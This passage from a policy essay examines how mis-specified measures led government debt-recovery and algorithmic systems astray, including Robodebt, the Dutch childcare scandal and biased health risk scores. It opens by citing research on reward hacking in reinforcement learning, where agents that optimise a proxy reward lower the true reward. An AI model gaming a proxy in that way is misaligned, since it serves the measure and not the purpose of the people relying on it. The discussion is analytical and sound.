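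Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of hackability is very strict. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice, partly because the definition also covers a valuable policy that gets a low proxy score, which is usually less worrying than a harmful policy with a high one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse true result than the existing policy did. For a government, the existing policy could be the manual process that it plans to replace.

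Experiments with software agents suggest that the problem is common. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others in which optimising proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point often reduced the true reward. Sometimes the proxy and true rewards rise together before the true reward suddenly collapses. Departments do not behave like learning algorithms, but for both, early success on a measure is weak evidence that optimising it further will help.

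### Health costs as a proxy for illness

American health systems use software to identify patients with complex needs who could receive extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product that predicted the cost of a patient's future care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting this disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

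Although sick people generally need more treatment, cost was a misleading proxy for illness because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* adds that unequal access makes White people more likely to seek treatment. Two people might have the same five chronic conditions, but one sees several specialists and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot easily get to a clinic and costs $8,000. The software will rank the first above the second for extra care even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

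The software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so an auditor who checked only whether the predictions were correct would have approved it. The fault was in using cost as the measure, so better spending records would not have fixed it.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. An improvement this large is good evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*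 notes that the original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not hold for others. The manufacturer's national check makes it less likely that the problem was limited to one hospital.

Past debts and fraud findings pose a similar problem when used as targets, because they partly reflect how an agency has treated people. Selective labels make the problem worse.

### Mistake, indifference or intent

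The health software's harm to Black patients can be explained without assuming that anyone intended it. The motives behind debt recovery schemes are more open to dispute. Some schemes were unlawful and some were deliberately harsh, so the term "mis-specified objective" can sound like an excuse, as if officials had made a technical mistake.

*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) gives this objection serious support. It argues, in reply to Kerr, that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so rewards that look foolish can make sense. A government may want correct payments and also want to cut spending, discourage claims or look tough on fraud. If those other aims matter more, a measure that ignores false debts may suit it well. The measure is then a poor guide to the purpose written in the law, but not because ministers have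 misunderstood anything.

Calling an objective mis-specified does not explain why people chose it. The people who decide what an agency counts can be to blame for deciding carelessly or for ignoring warnings afterwards. Goodhart described authorities deliberately changing their behaviour to claim success. Mis-specification would be an excuse only if nobody could have known better, and in several of these cases people did know better.

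Whether a scheme was lawful is also a separate question from whether it used a good measure. Denmark's collection system took unlawful steps to collect debts that were mostly real. Britain's earnings limit for carers is lawful, but a carer who earns a few pounds over it can end up owing thousands. Robodebt was unlawful and used a bad measure. A court could stop the income averaging, but that alone would not have made the department count the people it had underpaid.

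How officials responded when they learned of the errors helps distinguish their possible motives, especially if corrections would have hurt the figures. People who made an honest mistake should correct it even if that makes their results look worse. HMRC comes closest to this because it restored its payroll check once it understood the problem, though it was slow to stop opening enquiries.

Indifferent officials know about the errors but will not give up the results that depend on them. The best Australian evidence of this is Withnell's reported reply to DSS that meeting its objections to averaging would put the $1.2 billion out of reach. An honest misunderstanding of the method cannot explain that reply. It also doesn't suggest that he wanted innocent people to pay, since $1.2 billion in real debts would have served him equally well. Averaging also let some people off part of what they owed,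 which makes it an odd choice for anyone who wanted to be harsh. Other officials may have sincerely believed that averaging was legal, so they need not all have had the same motive.

There is stronger evidence that the Dutch full-repayment rule was intentional. The department defended it in court as a deterrent and applied it even when it knew exactly how little a parent had failed to pay, so more accurate information would not have changed its decisions. The evidence is still mixed, because officials had tried to soften the rule in 2014.

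A clearer test of officials' motives would be to offer them a change that removed false debts without reducing their measured results. Those who were mistaken or indifferent would have no reason to refuse, but those who wanted the scheme to frighten claimants might. Such offers are rare in the historical record. DSS's proposal to exclude people who were likely to get false debts would have lowered the savings forecast, so both indifferent and vindictive officials had a reason to refuse it.

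Researchers can test whether the objective caused the errors by changing it and keeping the same records. If it did, the pattern of errors should change. Without such a test, one can blame almost any bad result on the objective after the event. The pattern did change in the simulated American tax audits, where a new target reversed the racial gap, and in the health software. Nobody has run such a test on Robodebt. Averaging produced errors in both directions, so unfit data account for many of the wrong amounts, whatever the department was trying to achieve. The savings target better explains why the department applied averaging to so many people and kept using it after the warnings.

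## What the cases share, where they differ, and which checks worked

Nobody can rerun most of these schemes with a different objective, so the best remaining evidence comes from comparing them with one another.

| Case | Stated aim | Measure of success | What the records could not show | Who had to prove what | How the error surfaced | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Recover overpaid benefits | Debts and savings | When in the year people earned their income | Recipients had to disprove an average | Internal advice in 2014, public criticism in 2016, lawsuits in 2019 | 2015–2019 |
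| Unemployment insurance, Michigan | Find fraud | Cases decided without staff | Weekly earnings and intent | Workers had to answer an accusation | Staff, federal officials, lawsuits | 2013–2015 |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Help with childcare costs, stop fraud | Savings promised in a business case | Whether a gap in the paperwork meant fraud | Parents had to prove they had paid in full | Parents' objections, the ombudsman, parliament | 2009–2019 |
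| Debt collection, Denmark | Collect public debts | Staff savings | Which debts had expired | Debtors had to complain after the event | A review by the government's lawyers | 2013–2015 |
| Child Benefit, UK | Stop paying families who had left | Ineligible claims and losses prevented | Whether travellers had come home | Parents had to prove they lived in the UK | Telephone calls, members of Parliament, the press | August–October 2025 |
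| Carer's Allowance, UK | Support people who care for someone | Money recovered and overpayments prevented | Hours of care, some expenses | Carers had to report changes in earnings | Auditors and an independent review | 2015–2025 (faulty guidance) |
| Tax credit audits, US | Stop wrong claims | Share of audits that changed the tax due | Where children lived | Claimants had to send documents | Researchers with data from random audits | Changes began in 2023 |
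| Risk scores, France | Pay the right amount | Large, lasting overpayments | Whether an error was deliberate | Staff checked selected households | Campaigners and the agency's own study | Still in use |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Settle doubts before a debt built up | Applications worth investigating | How far past investigations were biased | Staff checked flagged applications | The city's own pilot | April–July 2023 |

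Several of these agencies, including Centrelink, HMRC and the IRS, treated a missing reply as evidence against the person, so it could count as a success in the agency's own figures. An agency could improve those figures by writing to old addresses or sending longer forms, and nobody could tell from the figures alone why they had improved.

The table cannot show how often debt recovery goes wrong, because people mostly study the schemes that fail. A programme in which caseworkers phone employers and close the innocent cases attracts little attention.

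### Rules, debts and legality

Fixed rules caused most of the harm. Centrelink divided annual income by 26, Michigan divided quarterly wages by 13, the Dutch tax office set a year's benefit at zero, and DWP withdrew a week's allowance from carers who earned a penny over the limit. Agencies in the Netherlands, France and the United States used statistical models only to help choose whom to check.

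One set of payslips can show that a fixed rule gives the wrong answer, so a single claimant like Deanna Amato can expose the fault. A biased selection model is harder to challenge, because a household that faces a check cannot tell whether a fair model would have chosen it too. The French claimants relied on a study by CNAF's own statisticians, and measuring the racial gap in American audits took about 148 million tax returns.

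Governments can correct their errors more easily when the debts are false. The Australian government could refund everyone whose debt depended on averaging, although some of them had probably been overpaid. Denmark had real debts mixed with expired ones, and was still writing off doubtful claims more than ten years after it stopped automatic collection. Many Dutch parents owed something, but far less than the tax office demanded, so it would have been wrong either to cancel the whole debt or to enforce all of it.

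Stricter courts would not have prevented every case. Income averaging was unlawful in Australia, and Michigan's automatic fraud findings violated federal regulations. But for eight years the highest Dutch administrative court upheld full repayment, and Britain's earnings limit for carers is lawful.

### Which checks had the evidence and the power

| Check | Access to evidence | Power to stop the scheme | Where it helped | Where it failed |
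|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Could find a legal flaw without data | None unless the agency accepted it | Denmark, 2015 | Robodebt, 2014 |
| Pilot | Good if it compared results with the truth | None unless the agency was willing to stop | Amsterdam, 2023 | Robodebt, 2015 |
| Human review | Good if staff could get other records | One case at a time | Australia's manual process | Michigan |
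| Individual appeal | Good in the case at hand | One case at a time | Some Robodebt recipients | Robodebt as a whole |
| Ombudsmen and auditors | Good if officials told the truth | Usually only recommendations | Carer's Allowance | Robodebt, 2017 |
| Higher courts | Good, but late | Yes | Australia and the Netherlands, 2019 | The Netherlands, 2011–2019 |
| Journalists and researchers | Complaints or data from many cases | None | Child Benefit, American tax audits | Robodebt, 2016–2019 |

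In Australia, DSS had legal advice against averaging before Robodebt began, but a different department, Human Services, ran Centrelink. In Denmark, SKAT stopped automatic collection the same day the government's lawyers advised against it. The lawyers had spent six weeks testing a system already in use, which made their advice harder to dismiss than a warning about a proposal. SKAT probably also had less to lose, because its system was collecting badly, while Human Services had a $1.2 billion forecast to protect.

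*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found that this sort of calculation mattered in many of the 43 disputes it studied, which ranged from exam grades to police surveillance. Organisations weighed what they would lose by giving way against what they would lose by carrying on, and tended to change course sooner if they had an alternative ready. In 2020, for example, Britain abandoned algorithm-set exam grades within months because teachers' assessments could replace them. HMRC also had an alternative in 2025, since it could bring back the payroll check it had dropped.

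A pilot is useful only if it compares the system's answers with something more reliable. Robodebt's pilot showed that averaging produced debts, which was never in doubt. HMRC's pilot included a payroll check, but HMRC then rolled out a different process. Amsterdam's pilot was more useful because it measured the model's bias on real applications. People outside government can run tests too. Johnson and colleagues describe how legal aid organisations in Missouri worked with researchers and home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, which let them estimate the effects of a proposed algorithm for allocating care.

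Human reviewers made a difference when they had other evidence and the authority to act on it, as Australian caseworkers did before Robodebt. Michigan's investigators, however, had to apply the same decision rules as the software, and the HMRC staff who suspended Child Benefit had little evidence beyond a match with travel records.

Ombudsmen and auditors depend on what officials tell them, which is how the 2017 Australian investigation went wrong. They do better when they can count something for themselves. British auditors, for example, established that DWP had dealt with only about half of its alerts about carers without having to settle a legal argument.

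Publicity sometimes stops a system quickly. According to Johnson and colleagues, Oregon's human services department decided to halt a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story, four years into the pilot. During those two weeks, a US senator had contacted the department about racial bias. In Australia, averaging continued for almost three years after critics began attacking it publicly in late 2016.

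Courts can order an agency to stop, but they take a long time. Owners voluntarily dropped most of the abandoned algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, and those that ended through courts or regulators took significantly longer. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice to challenge a formula that set budgets for disabled people's care. The state settled in 2017 but had still not fully carried out the settlement nine years later, according to Pi and colleagues.

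The two studies are not independent, because Pi and colleagues took many of their candidate cases from the earlier one. Both relied on public records and press coverage, so they are better evidence of how organisations respond to a challenge than of how often challenges succeed.

### Why appeals left the method in place

Suppose an agency raises 100,000 false debts of $2,000 each. If 2% of people appeal, as in Robodebt's pilot, and all of them win, the agency gives up $4 million but still claims $196 million, so it barely misses its target. It may prefer to concede, as the Australian government tried to do in the Masterton case, because a contested case could produce a ruling that applies to everyone.

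Arkansas did much the same after an algorithm cut many disabled people's hours of home care. Pi and colleagues report that officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit or a change to the algorithm. The state also argued that people had to exhaust its own appeals before going to court, but the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected this. Johnson and colleagues add that the state paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others with similar losses received no compensation. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where an organisation stopped using an algorithm, it did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions.

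Rulings that apply to everyone are not always a protection, as the Dutch judgments in favour of full repayment showed.

People also need evidence to appeal successfully. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system worked or whom it affected, and in one of the 11 where they had not. Explanations alone made no visible difference. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no evidence they could test, and all four challenges failed.

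The true effect of evidence is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and strong cases are more likely to persuade a judge to order disclosure, as Stewart acknowledges. One person coded all the cases, and in borderline ones, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a good argument could itself put a case in the successful group.

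Stewart proposes letting people change the inputs to a decision to see whether the result changes. For fraud detection, where this might help people evade checks, a licensed representative would do the testing. The woman in the Robodebt example could have entered her real employment dates and seen the debt disappear. A Dutch parent who was €100 short would have gained much less, because the test would only have confirmed the effect of a rule that the courts accepted at the time.

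### Present rules

In April and May 2019, while Robodebt was running, the Australian government consulted on voluntary principles for AI, including "an efficient process" for people to challenge an algorithm's use or output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the submissions. Submitters disagreed about what this principle meant, but they saw it as a way to protect individuals and expected it to work much like challenges to human decisions. Robodebt recipients could already ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, so the scheme might have formally satisfied the principle.

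In 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Two of them asked it to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit those decisions. Under the framework, people would get plain-language information and a clear route to review, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Expert access would have helped most against Robodebt, because anyone who tested the averaging rule on irregular wages would have seen the problem. But the experts would have needed to publish their results, or Human Services could have ignored them as it ignored DSS.

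A more modest change to Australian privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. Someone who reads the policy will learn that software was involved, but not whether her debt is correct.

The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the previous tribunal in October 2024, can send cases of wider significance to a special panel, whose guidance other members must take into account. This should make it harder for a department that keeps losing on the same point to treat each loss as a one-off. But the tribunal reviews individual decisions, so it still cannot order a department to stop using a method on people who do not appeal.

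The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Its requirements for high-risk AI include rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for uses such as benefits.

Even in full force, the Act would not cover many of the failures described here. It does not treat software as AI if the software only carries out rules written by people. That probably excludes Robodebt's averaging, Michigan's wage-spreading and most of what went wrong in Denmark. The Act would also not cover the Dutch full-repayment rule, which did not depend on software. The Dutch risk model is the clearest candidate for coverage. CNAF's score is more debatable, because the agency uses it to choose whom to check, not to directly reduce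 anyone's benefit.

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives agencies more data and stronger collection powers. DWP can require banks to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above the legal limit. It can also take money directly from the bank accounts of some people who are no longer on benefits, after giving them notice and a chance to respond. The government says staff will make any decision about entitlement, and the Act provides for independent review of the bank-data power.

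These safeguards address some of the British failures, but not all. A bank balance, like a travel record, gives a reason to ask a question, but it does not show whether the savings include money that the benefit rules ignore, such as some compensation payments. Staff need time and other evidence to find that out. More data would also have done little to help carers whose alerts DWP left unread.

### Three Australian disputes in 2026

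Australian employers who pay too little into their workers' retirement accounts (superannuation), or pay late, owe the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) a superannuation guarantee charge (SGC). In 2026 the ATO sent "nudge" letters to businesses that appeared from its data to have underpaid. *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga* (Tse, 2026) cites a restructuring expert who pointed to more than 30 letters warning owners that they could be audited unless they paid or proved the data wrong. Critics compared the letters to Robodebt.

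The comparison is fair in one respect, because the employer has to disprove a discrepancy. The underlying data also has known faults. The ATO's *Superannuation Administration Group key messages 26 August 2026* (2026) lists incorrect dates of birth, missing matching information and unexpected payroll identifiers among the problems that have affected contribution matching. It is unclear whether these problems caused any of the disputed letters.

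But a business normally has its own payroll records and a legal duty to keep them, while Robodebt recipients had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before. Also, if the ATO ignores a genuine shortfall, a worker loses retirement savings. According to ATO figures in Tse (2026), *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*, over $7 billion of the $120 billion in entitlements due each year goes unpaid. The agency reported collecting $2.2 billion in liabilities.

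These totals are a good reason to check employers, but they do not show how many letters were right. Some owners may pay a doubtful sum to avoid an audit, which would still count as money collected. Thirty examples from one adviser cannot establish an error rate either. The ATO could estimate it much better by checking a random sample of letters against payroll records.

Part of the ATO's defence is that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what taxpayers owe (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). Jeremy Hirschhorn, a senior ATO official, told a parliamentary committee that the office had used "what would be described as AI for decades", but separately from its data matching. This may well be true, but it does not address the complaint about the letters, and Robodebt's averaging did not need AI either.

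The letters stopped soon after the complaints became public. Accountants raised the issue in September, the committee questioned officials on 28 October, and the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed on 17 November that the ATO had paused the letters while it improved its processes. Support from accountants and the opposition probably helped small businesses. Santhebennur's *Small businesses rally against ATO crackdown* (2026) lists the opposition leader and the shadow treasurer among the politicians at a rally outside Parliament on 23 November. The organisers wanted a 12-month pause in enforcement against businesses that were engaging with the ATO. Such a pause would go well beyond correcting bad data, since it would also delay the collection of genuine debts.

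The pause gives the ATO a chance to measure whether its letters are accurate and clear, which it has a poor record of doing. The Tax Ombudsman's *Letters from the ATO* (2025) found that only 41% of ATO letters had any measure of effectiveness, and that feedback could take several years to lead to changes. The group that reviewed letters represented only tax professionals' views.

The second dispute is about the government's decision to resume payment penalties for jobseekers, who can lose money if they miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that officials could consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically. The argument for penalties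 is that Parliament has attached conditions to these payments, and some people may ignore them if there are no consequences. New software can make the process lawful, but an official still has to find out why someone missed an appointment before that person loses money, because an attendance record cannot show the reason.

In the third dispute, a union has called for a halt to complex automated decisions. The government has a reasonable case for keeping much of its automation, which can pay people quickly and prevent mistakes, as France's pre-filled declarations are meant to do. Stopping a system can also leave cases unresolved, as it did for Danes who could not pay off debts that the state could not verify. The effect of a halt would depend on what "complex" means. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, so a halt that covered only complicated calculations would have let it continue. A halt on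 decisions that depend on facts missing from the government's records would have stopped it without affecting routine payments.
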